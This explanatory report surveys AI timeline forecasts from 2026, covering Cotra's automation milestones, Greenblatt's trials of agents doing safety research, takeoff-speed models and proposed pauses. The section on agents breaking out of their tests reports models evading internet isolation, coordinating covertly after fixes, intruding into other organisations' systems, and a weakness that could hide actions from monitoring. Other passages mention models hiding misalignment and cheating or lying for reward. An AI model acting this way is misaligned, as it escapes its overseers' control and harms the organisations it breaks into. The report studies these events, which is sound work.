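Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but that depends heavily on whether the disputed paper counts. She had expected about five of the ten tasks to be done by the end of December, and 60% of the time had passed, so an even pace would have produced three. Three were done or probably done, which put AI exactly on schedule without the paper and a third ahead with it. AI had produced formally checked answers to more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain its work well enough to write the paper unaided. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she considered the prediction effectively beaten.

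Cotra was cautious about applying the faster pace to her extreme milestones. She had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, and people she respected had told her in January that the forecasts were somewhat too optimistic about AI's progress. The results were also uneven. Mathematics, where a program can check a proof, was far ahead of her expectations, but agents still lacked the reliability and judgement for the wedding task. Alignment research includes work of both kinds, so progress on proofs is a poor guide to when AI could do all of it.

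### Six milestones

Cotra had seen how loosely people use the term AGI. On a panel in 2024, the moderator defined it as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven or eight of the roughly ten panellists expected it by 2030, but eight also thought that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When Cotra asked about this, they switched to a much weaker definition.

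In early 2026 Cotra proposed more precise terms in Planned Obsolescence. She argued that when a forecaster expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the expected wait. Her milestones compare how fast a field advances with AI alone, with humans alone, and with both.

adequacy: AI alone > 0  
parity: AI alone > humans alone  
supremacy: AI alone > AI and humans together

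Harvests would collapse without tractors and other machines, but farming has not reached adequacy because machines cannot produce a harvest without people. Chess has reached supremacy because a human partner contributes nothing to a strong program and only adds cost.

Supremacy can come well after parity. Suppose an AI company makes 300 units of progress a year with its staff and its AI, 60 with its staff alone, and 70 with its AI alone. It has passed parity, but losing the staff would cut its progress by 77%. Cotra's January definition of near-full automation allows a cut of no more than 25%, so in principle it could come much later than parity. By August she thought the two would arrive at about the same time, which implies that AI goes quickly from just matching the staff's contribution to a point where the staff are hardly needed.

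She applied the three terms to both AI research and AI production, which gave six milestones. AI production includes chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. She thought AI research was close to adequacy and might have reached it. Her best guess was that agents working without people would get stuck within weeks, but tens of thousands of them might conceivably make slow progress over years. Nobody is likely to know at the time that AI research has reached adequacy, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it.

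Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year. In April 2026, Redwood Research reported her medians for the two parity milestones alongside Greenblatt's.

| Milestone | Cotra | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in AI research | early 2030 | early 2031 |
| Parity in AI production | mid-2032 | late 2034 (also requires parity in war) |

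Cotra and Greenblatt differ by about a year on research and by more than two years on production. Some of the gap on production arises because Greenblatt's milestone includes war, while Cotra expects fully automated armies by a later milestone, supremacy in production. That can't explain the gap on research. Greenblatt expects research to take a year longer, which probably makes his date for production later too.

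Cotra's longer-range dates also seem to have changed less than her predictions for 2026. Her forecast of research parity in early 2030 and supremacy a year later is consistent with the TED-AI date she gave in October 2025, before Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out.

Research parity is a reasonable marker for the opening of the window. She thinks it would be like having millions of AI researchers instead of thousands. Production supremacy would come well after the window had closed, because by then AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. Tom Davidson, her former colleague at Open Philanthropy, made a similar distinction between research and production in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought. She recommended the paper in the October interview because most discussion covers only the loop in which AI improves software,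 whereas AI that makes more of itself also needs chips, the machines that make them, and raw materials.

AI could become able to survive without people before it reached parity in production. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considered it plausible that an AI population could sustain itself and grow without humans within five to ten years (2031 to 2036). She debated this with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in the magazine Asterisk. The introduction to their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, says that she thinks it is nearly imminent and he thinks it might never happen. They disagreed about the state of humanoid robots, whether companies would have a financial reason to automate everything, and how much factory work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Even very fast progress in AI research would not settle those questions.

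## Evidence from use: help with alignment research and dangerous behaviour

In 2026, people could begin to judge when the window would open and close by watching AI at work. A few researchers had AI agents carry out pieces of alignment research, which is direct evidence about the opening date. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into other organisations' computer systems, which is evidence about the closing date. Forecasters revised their dates several times that year, mostly because of measurements of what AI could do and how much it sped up research. None appears to have moved a date because of the break-ins.

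### Greenblatt's attempts to automate safety research

In early 2026 Ryan Greenblatt tried to get AI agents to carry out empirical safety projects largely by themselves. He wanted to get the research done and to learn what was stopping AI from doing more of it and what would have to change before people could safely leave the work to AI. He described the results in the Redwood Research post in which he nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028.

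Greenblatt wrote software to coordinate the agents, and they completed small, fairly straightforward projects that would take an unassisted person between a day and a few weeks. Three weeks is about 120 working hours, ten times METR's estimate of the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, but the two figures aren't comparable. METR gives every model the same fixed tasks, whereas Greenblatt picked projects he wanted done and kept adjusting his set-up until the agents got further.

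At first, Greenblatt's main problem was unfinished work. Claude Opus 4.5 was consistently less thorough than he had asked it to be and often skipped large parts of a task. Better prompts and coordination fixed much of this, but he still lost a good deal of productivity to what he calls mundane misalignment, meaning ordinary failures to do what the user wants.

By the time Greenblatt wrote the post, the agents' poor judgement had become the biggest obstacle. They made somewhat bad choices, or thought a result was good when it wasn't. He could often make up for this by having them do a project far more thoroughly, which in effect meant a lot of extra low-value work. This works well for experiments that need little computing power, but it is much less useful when each experiment needs a large computing cluster or when the idea behind the project is bad.

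On the large software projects he ran with the same set-up, he thought it would be worth having a person spend 15 minutes every day or so giving the agents tips. The agents lost sight of the bigger picture and made mistakes that were obvious even to someone who hardly knew the project, but they weren't especially good at taking advice.

Greenblatt expected that agents would soon often be able to do many weeks' worth of safety research if most of it was well specified. He presumed the same would hold for capabilities research that doesn't need much computing power. Progress that makes AI more useful for alignment therefore also speeds up the development of more dangerous systems, as in Carlsmith's two feedback loops. Alignment research might benefit slightly more than capabilities research for a while if its experiments tend to need less computing power.

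As a hypothetical example, suppose a safety team spends 40% of its time running well-specified experiments and 60% choosing and interpreting them. If such agents ran all the experiments, the team could do about 1.7 times as much research (1/0.6). If checking the agents' work took a tenth of the team's original time, this would fall to about 1.4 times (1/0.7). The team could gain more by switching to projects that consist mostly of experiments, but it would then be choosing its research based on what AI can do.

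### Problems that someone else has defined

Anthropic published a study of "automated alignment researchers" in August 2026. These AI agents worked on ten target failures, and 28 human researchers worked on seven of them. Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, so the study is a poor basis for estimating how many human researchers the agents could replace. The agents were also given their target failures, so they didn't have to decide which problems were worth studying.

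Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to answer two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question themselves may be unusually demanding judges. Still, the result matches Greenblatt's experience, in which agents could do the work but had trouble telling whether it was any good.

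These trials mostly cover research where the problem is already defined and an experiment can show whether a solution works. They provide little evidence about conceptual work, such as predicting the behaviour of much smarter systems or judging whether an argument that a system is safe is sound. The closest evidence on conceptual work is METR's November finding that models designed no useful new evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

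Daniel Kokotajlo thinks some of the most important alignment problems are hard to check. In an interview recorded in late July for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Rodriguez asked him why companies couldn't just keep fixing problems as they appeared. Kokotajlo answered that the worst failures might not appear until it was too late. A very capable misaligned agent might realise it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to. Agents make so much progress on software by testing and trying again, but a developer cannot simply do that with such failures.

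The trials gave mixed evidence about when the window opens. They suggest that AI can already do some alignment research, so if the window opens gradually, it had begun to open by early 2026. But Greenblatt moved his forecast earlier mainly because of results on software tasks, and he counted the agents' mistakes in research projects as evidence against an earlier date. The evidence closest to alignment research therefore pointed to a later opening than the evidence from software did.

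### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an internal-only research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

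OpenAI concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security. It traced the behaviour back to May, more than two months before the break-in, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. An incident on 4 July gave the company another warning. It removed the means the agents were using to coordinate and fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents found another way to communicate when testing resumed, according to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026).

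Similarly, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

In September another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research reported that month that their pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers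 had not verified this.

In September, OpenAI also said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its own framework for dangerous capabilities. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

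People could still stop the agents in each case, so the window had not closed in the sense of an unstoppable catastrophe. The July evaluations also involved reduced safeguards and tasks that called for hacking, so they are a poor sample of everyday use. OpenAI took two months to act effectively on the behaviour, and its first repair failed, which is more worrying for the closing date. If AI abilities keep doubling every few months, a company that needs two months to notice a problem will face noticeably stronger agents by the time it responds.

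### What the forecasters said about dates

Two of the forecasters, Cotra and Greenblatt, investigated the July incident with Hjalmar Wijk, Cotra's colleague at METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices, where they tried to understand how the agents had behaved. Neither Cotra nor Greenblatt seems to have attached a new forecast to the findings. Cotra was also due to brief US senators on AI risk on 16 September, alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

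Kokotajlo recorded his 80,000 Hours interview about two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. His median for full AI R&D automation was the end of 2028, and he thought that under current conditions AI systems were more likely than not to turn on people. Three weeks later, he and Eli Lifland adjusted their model's dates in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, but neither gave the break-ins as a reason.

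In September Kokotajlo wrote that AI companies "can't even align or control their AIs today", in a post quoted by CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The remark was about control and included no new date. According to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's account of a later interview, he gave about even odds of superintelligence by 2029, without tying the figure to the incidents. In November the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, but in response to METR's report on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research's chief executive, doesn't appear to have published a revision because of the incidents either.

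This is less strange than it sounds, because the milestones these forecasters publish depend only on what AI can do. The incidents are mainly evidence about how capable a system can become before people lose the ability to manage it. Call that level *M*. If capability grows at a steady rate *g*, then lowering the estimate of *M* by some amount brings the closing date forward by

change in closing date = change in *M* / *g*

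For example, suppose a forecaster measures capability with Epoch AI's index, which rises by about 15 points a year. After the break-ins, she decides that people will lose control at a score five points lower than she had thought. Her closing date moves four months earlier, while her dates for the Automated Coder, TED-AI and superintelligence stay the same. A reader who follows only the published milestones would miss the change.

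The incidents could also move the closing date later if companies respond by building better safeguards, which raises *M*. OpenAI did tighten its security after July, but the September incident and the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found suggest that it still needed much improvement.

### Christiano's closing date

One researcher from outside the three groups, Paul Christiano, did connect the July incident to a date. He leads the Alignment Research Center, co-invented a widely used method of training AI on human feedback, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three public lectures he gave in November 2026, with an introduction. Christiano argues that the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He says the main differences were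 that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

If he is right, the agents fell short of a takeover attempt largely because of their goals. A change in those goals could bring the closing date forward even if the agents became little more capable. Christiano worries about this because he thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes just teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

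BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he told his audience there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a "material risk" within six to 18 months. The material risk would therefore start between about May 2027 and May 2028. He bases these dates on the break-in and on the speed of AI progress, particularly a burst of mathematical results in October. He thinks something similar could happen in machine-learning research.

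Christiano's range comes before Kokotajlo's July median for full AI R&D automation, and the AI Futures Project's November forecast of full automation in 2027 falls within Christiano's range. "Material risk" is a much weaker claim than a median, so the dates don't conflict. But people could lose control before AI can do all of the research. In that case, a window that starts at full automation would never open, and the only AI help with alignment would come from systems like the ones in Greenblatt's trials, which need people to choose the projects and check the results.

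Misbehaviour by AI agents can also delay the start of the period for AI-assisted alignment research. Greenblatt already had to spend effort getting agents to finish their work, and a company that has just caught its agents evading its controls has good reason to restrict them. Brendan Halstead's worry that alignment problems could hold back coding uplift applies to safety research too. The same misbehaviour could therefore make the period start later and end earlier.

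### Forecasts that leave out deliberate delay

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown that governments or companies might choose. The forecasters think this is more informative than guessing how much slowing there will be, and it lets readers add their own delay. Small differences between the August dates and earlier ones could therefore partly reflect a change in what was being forecast.

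Greenblatt also mostly left aggressive action to slow AI out of his April forecasts, which he said was "possibly" a mistake. Zvi Mowshowitz likewise assumed in his November forecast that nobody would slow development, and said that collective action by companies or governments would make the dates later.

Past pauses affect these forecasts, because the authors start from the capabilities AI has at the time, but future pauses don't. A pause at one company may not affect the milestones, since they depend on whichever company is leading and a competitor might keep going.

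OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were short. In *Path to Astra* the company said that for two weeks in August it had stopped reinforcement learning meant for deployment, and that it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After the September incident it paused training of its most capable models again, and resumed on 1 October. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. If time horizons double every four months, two weeks of progress raises them by only about 8%.

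The September pause also covered more than training. OpenAI said it would stop evaluating its most capable models and stop letting them use tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Safety researchers who wanted those models to run experiments would have had to stop as well. A pause like this gives people time to repair their security, but it doesn't give them more time with AI models that can do useful research. To get that, a company would have to stop making its models more capable while continuing to use the ones it has.

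Others wanted longer delays. In July more than 1,100 scientists and senior staff at AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an extra year or two in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

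A delay of a year or two would matter more during the window for AI-assisted alignment research than before it. If the window would otherwise last a year, as Cotra feared, a delay in the middle would double or triple its length, while the same delay before it opened would add only lead time.

### A decade instead of a few months

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, proposed a much longer delay. Its authors include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt, according to the AI Futures Project's list of posts. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they believe that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. They recommend Plan A but do not predict that it will happen.

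In the plan, the United States and China agree to ban runaway AI research and to check each other's compliance. Other countries with major AI programmes or control over parts of the chip supply chain join later. Each country regulates its own companies, and all of them publish how they train their models. According to the plan, verification is feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. A secret project using smuggled chips would fall behind the open ones.

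In Plan A, AI continues to improve under the agreement, but at a more normal pace. The countries pause at TED-AI in the mid-2030s. Superintelligence follows in 2040, or later if alignment is still unsolved, because the agreement lets the pause continue indefinitely. TED-AI is usually a reasonable early marker for the end of the period for AI-assisted alignment research, but here people continue to manage systems at that level. They would have about five years with AI researchers as good as the best humans before anyone built something much smarter.

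Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thinks alignment needs years because developers will probably have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps restart some training with a different design. Making a system safe may also require extra computing power, and so longer training runs. He thought the work would probably take more than a year, and that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did it. But he found it plausible that aligned, human-level AI researchers could finish in a few years, if people first managed to build them and had a billion copies thinking 100 times faster than a person.

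That is equal to the labour of 100 billion human researchers. Since Kokotajlo still allows a few years for the work, he evidently doesn't think that more researchers can fully replace calendar time. He and someone content with a short window disagree mainly about how much of alignment research consists of steps that have to happen one after another. Many fast AI researchers can run many experiments at once, but if they have to wait for one long training run before designing the next, their numbers won't help much.

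A long delay is also risky because the agreement might break down. At the threefold annual growth that Kwa cites, the world would have nine times as much computing power after two years and 81 times as much after four. Kokotajlo expects that a renewed race would therefore go even faster than the one the agreement had stopped, leaving less time between useful and unmanageable AI. Under Plan A, if the agreement collapsed, the countries would destroy the data centres built since it was made, though each country would then have the most reason to keep them.

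The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Overall, he thinks people will not solve the alignment problem in time. He has also come to favour a smaller first step, in which the United States regulates its own companies and then invites China to match it. He thinks this would slow China too, since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. Among other measures, he suggests limiting the share of computing power that companies can spend on research, such as to 20%, with the rest going to customers.

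The authors' probability for Plan A gives a rough idea of how much their as-fast-as-feasible condition matters. Let *q* be the probability of a delay that pushes superintelligence beyond all the dates under consideration, and let *F*(*t*) be the probability that it arrives by date *t* if nobody slows down. The overall probability by date *t* is then (1 − *q*) × *F*(*t*), and the overall median is the date at which

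*F*(*t*) = 0.5 / (1 − *q*)

The median is the date by which superintelligence has a 53% chance of arriving in the full-speed forecast if *q* is 5%, or a 63% chance if *q* is 20%. Shorter slowdowns, such as the year or two that Amodei wants, would make the median even later.

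## How long the window lasts once AI research is automated

The benefit of a deliberate delay depends partly on how long the window would last without one, and estimates vary widely. Ajeya Cotra told Wiblin in October 2025 that she thought the time between AI automating AI research and uncontrollably powerful superintelligence might be a year or less. Elsewhere in the conversation she mentioned 12 months, two years and six years as possible lengths, without giving probabilities. She wants people to use that time to move enormous amounts of AI labour from making AI smarter to alignment research, defences against biological and cyber attacks, and better collective decisions. A company that needed six months to reorganise its research would use half of a one-year window but only a twelfth of a six-year one.

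Much of the uncertainty is about whether AI's research ability will grow faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements. If it does, AI may go from automating research to superintelligence within months. Otherwise, the same progress could take many years unless something else, such as more computing power, speeds it up.

### Whether each doubling is shorter than the last

The AI Futures Project expresses this with a ratio, *b*. It starts from the factor by which AI speeds up software research, and divides the time that factor takes to double by the time the previous doubling took. If *b* is below 1, each doubling is shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

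*T* × (1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ⁿ⁻¹) = *T* × (1 − *b*ⁿ) / (1 − *b*)

Small differences in *b* add up quickly. In the invented example below, the first doubling always takes four months.

| Months taken by | *b* = 0.7 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2nd doubling | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 3rd doubling | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 4th doubling | 1.4 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| 5th doubling | 1.0 | 4.0 | 8.3 |
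| First five together | 11.1 | 20.0 | 29.8 |
| First ten together | 13.0 | 40.0 | 103.8 |

Ten doublings make research about a thousand times faster. If *b* is 0.7, they take 13 months, and even infinitely many would take only 13.3 months, although there must be some limit to how good software can get. If *b* is 1.2, ten doublings take almost nine years.

The ratio also affects how much of the period alignment researchers would spend with more capable systems. With *b* at 0.7, the first two of five doublings take up 61% of the time and the last takes only about a month, so researchers would spend most of the period with the weakest systems. With *b* at 1.2, the first two take up 30% and the last takes more than eight months. A slow takeoff therefore gives researchers more time overall and a larger share of it with AI that can do the hardest alignment research.

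### What determines the ratio

On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained why he expects any very fast takeoff to come mainly from better research taste. As he recalled, even unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about 15 times in the AI Futures Model. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, which has much the same effect as more computing power.

In the simplest version of the model, AI with better taste does more useful research, the accumulated research makes software more efficient, and more efficient software produces AI with still better taste. Two numbers describe this loop. Let *β* be the number of tenfold increases in accumulated research that it takes to make software ten times as efficient. Let *m* be the number of tenfold increases in research speed that come from making software ten times as efficient. Each doubling of research speed then requires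 2^(*β*/*m*) times as much research as the previous one, but AI does it at twice the speed, so

*b* = 2^(*β*/*m*) / 2 = 2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

The AI Futures Project's median values in December 2025 were 0.315 for *β* and 0.248 for *m*. At these values, each doubling needs about 2.4 times as much research as the last, but AI does the research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.2 times as long. If *m* were only 27% higher, every doubling would take the same time. If it were higher still, research would accelerate without any growth in computing power.

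Neither number is easy to measure. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that the most important input was how quickly AI gains research taste as it becomes more capable, and that nobody seemed to have studied this publicly.

### The forecast of April 2025: about a year

When it was published, the AI 2027 scenario projected that research would accelerate strongly. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumed that the superhuman coder (SC) would arrive in March 2027, as it does in the scenario, and gave a median estimate of about a year from then to superintelligence.

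They divided that stretch into three steps. For each step, they estimated how long people would need without AI's help or more computing power for training, and then how much faster the work would go with AI's help.

| Milestone | Median date | 80% interval | Speed-up of software research | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | none | 5 times | 4 years, or none at all (15% chance) |
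| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | 2,000 times | none |

The superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at research than any person.

An SC would write code about 100 times faster than a company's staff, but it would speed up research much less, because choosing experiments and waiting for them to run would still take time. At five times the normal speed, four years of research takes almost ten months, and at 25 times it takes about two months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation let the speed-up rise during the step and gave a median of 0.3 years, or just under four months. Four forecasters working with FutureSearch had a combined median of 0.55 years.

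This step is especially valuable for alignment research because AI can already carry out nearly any experiment quickly, while people still direct the research and can notice if it goes wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a 15% chance that the step would not exist, because the first superhuman coder might also have the other research skills. They estimated a 25% chance that AI would need only new training environments, which people could build in about two years. In the remaining 60%, AI would need much more expensive training or a scientific advance, either of which would take people about five years.

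The estimates for the later steps have less support, because nobody has experience of improving a superhuman AI researcher without AI's help. It is hard to say with much confidence whether that would take people 19 years or 200. When Lifland described the method on AXRP, he considered these human-only times its biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask about them. Kokotajlo had made some of the estimates, and Lifland extrapolated from those to the other milestones.

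The one-year median was very uncertain, as the forecast's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from three months after SC to beyond 2100. The scenario reached superintelligence in December 2027, four months before the median date of April 2028. The forecast applied only if SC arrived very early.

The AI Futures Project later calculated that *b* was about 0.7 in this forecast. In the same post, it also wrote that each doubling takes 66% as long as the last, and the values it derived *b* from imply a range from 0.64 to 0.78, but all of these figures mean strong acceleration.

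### The revision of December 2025

When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model at the end of 2025, the median case changed from acceleration to deceleration. If only research taste improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. But successive doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as sharply as in the April forecast.

The change came mainly from a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The forecasters had no direct measurements of this, so they measured how long AI had taken to go from the level of ordinary people to that of the best in other skills. Other inputs explain less of the change. The April forecast had already used an estimate of how much better the best researchers are than typical ones, and the new model's assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find was fairly favourable to acceleration.

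The new model also lets computing power keep growing. The April version held it fixed, so research either sped up without limit or ran into steadily harder problems. With growing computing power, AI can keep improving at a reasonable rate even if taste alone wouldn't sustain it, which makes very long takeoffs less likely. With Lifland's settings, half of the simulations got from the Automated Coder (AC) to superintelligence within about five years, although most of them had no acceleration from taste alone.

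The rebuilt model gave a 38% chance of getting from SC to superintelligence within April's median of about a year, down from 50% in April. The match with the earlier 38% figure is apparently a coincidence, since that figure describes research taste alone and this one includes growth in computing power. Somebody preparing for a one-year window in April 2025 still had good reason to do so in December.

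The AI Futures Project also found that early automation and fast takeoff tended to go together. Among simulations in which SC arrived in 2027, 35% had a lower *b* than the April forecast, compared with about 17% of all simulations. The assumptions that let AI help more with research before SC also let it help more afterwards. On this view, the sooner capable AI arrived, the less time people would have both to prepare for it and to use it.

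Kokotajlo was not sure this was right. If automation takes longer to arrive, companies will have far more computing power by then, and the first AI able to do the research may use it very inefficiently. AI could then make enormous gains just by fixing the inefficiency, so the window could be very short.

### How Lifland adjusted the odds

Lifland thought takeoff would probably be faster than the model predicted, though he had moved its date for automated coding later. He slightly raised the probability of getting from AC to superintelligence within a year, and raised the probability of doing so within three years by much more.

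| Time from AC to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

His main reason was that the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware and the wider economy. These effects take longer to arrive than software improvements, but he thought they might matter within a year. They are especially important if research taste doesn't produce an explosion on its own, so he changed the three-year probability most.

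Lifland also expected companies to change what they research. Much current AI research needs a lot of computing power because skilled people are scarce and expensive. With huge amounts of AI labour, a company could choose problems that need more thinking and fewer large experiments. The model doesn't include this possibility. Lifland thought mistakes he hadn't found would probably make takeoff slower than the model predicted, but he thought the reasons to expect a faster takeoff were stronger.

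In an AXRP interview before the April 2026 revision, he gave a median of two years from AC to superintelligence and an 80th percentile of about ten years, which implies roughly a one-in-five chance that the window would last a decade or more. He thought such slow takeoffs were less urgent to plan for because people could deal with them later.

Kokotajlo adjusted his own forecast in the same direction, moving probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. His median time from automated coding to superintelligence was about a year and a half. He trusted the model less on takeoff than on the date of automated coding, and didn't expect 2026 to bring much evidence about takeoff. He thought disagreements about how to build such a model mattered more than disagreements about its parameter values.

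AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters at a July 2025 workshop also failed to agree on whether automating AI research was more likely to make progress accelerate or level off, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). Toner and her colleagues doubted that new data on automation would be enough to settle the disagreement, because the participants began from different assumptions about how AI research works. For instance, someone who expected acceleration might see AI writing most of a company's code as the start of an intelligence explosion, while a sceptic would expect progress to stall at the next task AI couldn't do. The contributors included Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027.

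### Davidson and Houlden's estimate

Tom Davidson, whose 2023 takeoff model the AI Futures Project drew on, also returned to the question with Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from different evidence, which according to the AI Futures Project is mainly measurements of how much less computing power AI needs over time to reach the same performance. They then raise their estimates, because better software also lets AI do more with the same computing power. Finally, they convert the gains into an equivalent increase in the number of researchers working in parallel.

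Their calculation depends on *r*, which measures the returns to research. If *r* is above 1, research by AI accelerates with no extra computing power. The AI 2027 authors used a similar parameter in April 2025 and give the conversion

*b* = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

On this scale, the April forecast used 1.56 and 2.77 at different points, and the median case in December corresponds to about 0.79.

The AI Futures Project thinks research taste is a more natural unit than the number of parallel workers. This is plausible when computing power is scarce, since a thousand extra researchers with ordinary judgement would mostly be waiting to run experiments. The project's model can also include growth in computing power, and it derives AI's abilities at the start of the takeoff from the same assumptions used to forecast when the Automated Coder arrives. Davidson and Houlden had to adjust for these separately.

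But Davidson and Houlden have better data for their main input. Researchers have measured software efficiency for years, and had published almost nothing on AI's research taste when the AI Futures Project built its model. However, nearly all the efficiency data comes from research by people, so it shows how quickly ideas get harder to find, but much less about how good AI will become at finding them. The two approaches are therefore most useful for checking different halves of the feedback loop.

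### The changes of August 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its takeoff forecasts in two ways that partly cancel out. One change accounts for the time it takes to train a new model. Earlier versions assumed that AI benefited from a better algorithm as soon as somebody discovered it, but most such improvements don't help until a company trains a model with them.

This matters most in the fastest simulations. In the earlier example with *b* at 0.7, every doubling from the fifth onwards takes less than a month, and the eighth takes about ten days. If each doubling needs a newly trained model and training takes at least a month, ten doublings take about 16 months instead of 13. The change hardly affects a takeoff in which each doubling already takes half a year. In the project's own runs, it made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. It also makes it possible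 to use the model to estimate how much a limit on computing power would slow progress.

The other change made the predicted takeoff faster. P-Zero Research's preliminary results on research taste led Lifland to raise both of his estimates about it. He raised his measure of how quickly AI's taste moves through the human range from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of how much value the best researchers get from an experiment, relative to typical ones, from 3.7 times to 4 times.

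These small changes matter because Lifland's median case was already near the point where research starts to accelerate. If taste improves by the same factor at each step through the human range, the changes raise *m* by about 16%. With December's median values, this would lower *b* from 1.2 to 1.07. The same rough calculation gives a *b* of about 0.9 for Kokotajlo's estimates of 3 and 4, which he had not changed because his figure for the speed of improvement was already higher than the other authors'. The two men's median assumptions about research taste therefore seem to fall on opposite sides of the dividing line.

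Brendan Halstead, who was publishing his own forecasts for the first time, further adjusted the time from AC to TED-AI. To allow for AI's help with hardware, he capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. To allow for steps that must happen in sequence, he gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. AI research has many more stages than any such model includes, and he thought the missing ones would mostly prevent very short takeoffs.

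The new results are some of the first direct evidence about the quantity that most affects how long the window lasts. They are limited because the tasks had checkable answers, unlike much AI research, and the evaluation was unpublished when the forecasters used it.

### Medians 3.5 years apart, with 1.75 years between the events

In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt estimated that the median time between AI R&D parity and TED-AI was about 1.75 years, if parity arrived before 2035. That is about half the gap between his April 2026 medians for the two events, which were about three and a half years apart and, taken alone, would suggest a much longer window than Cotra's.

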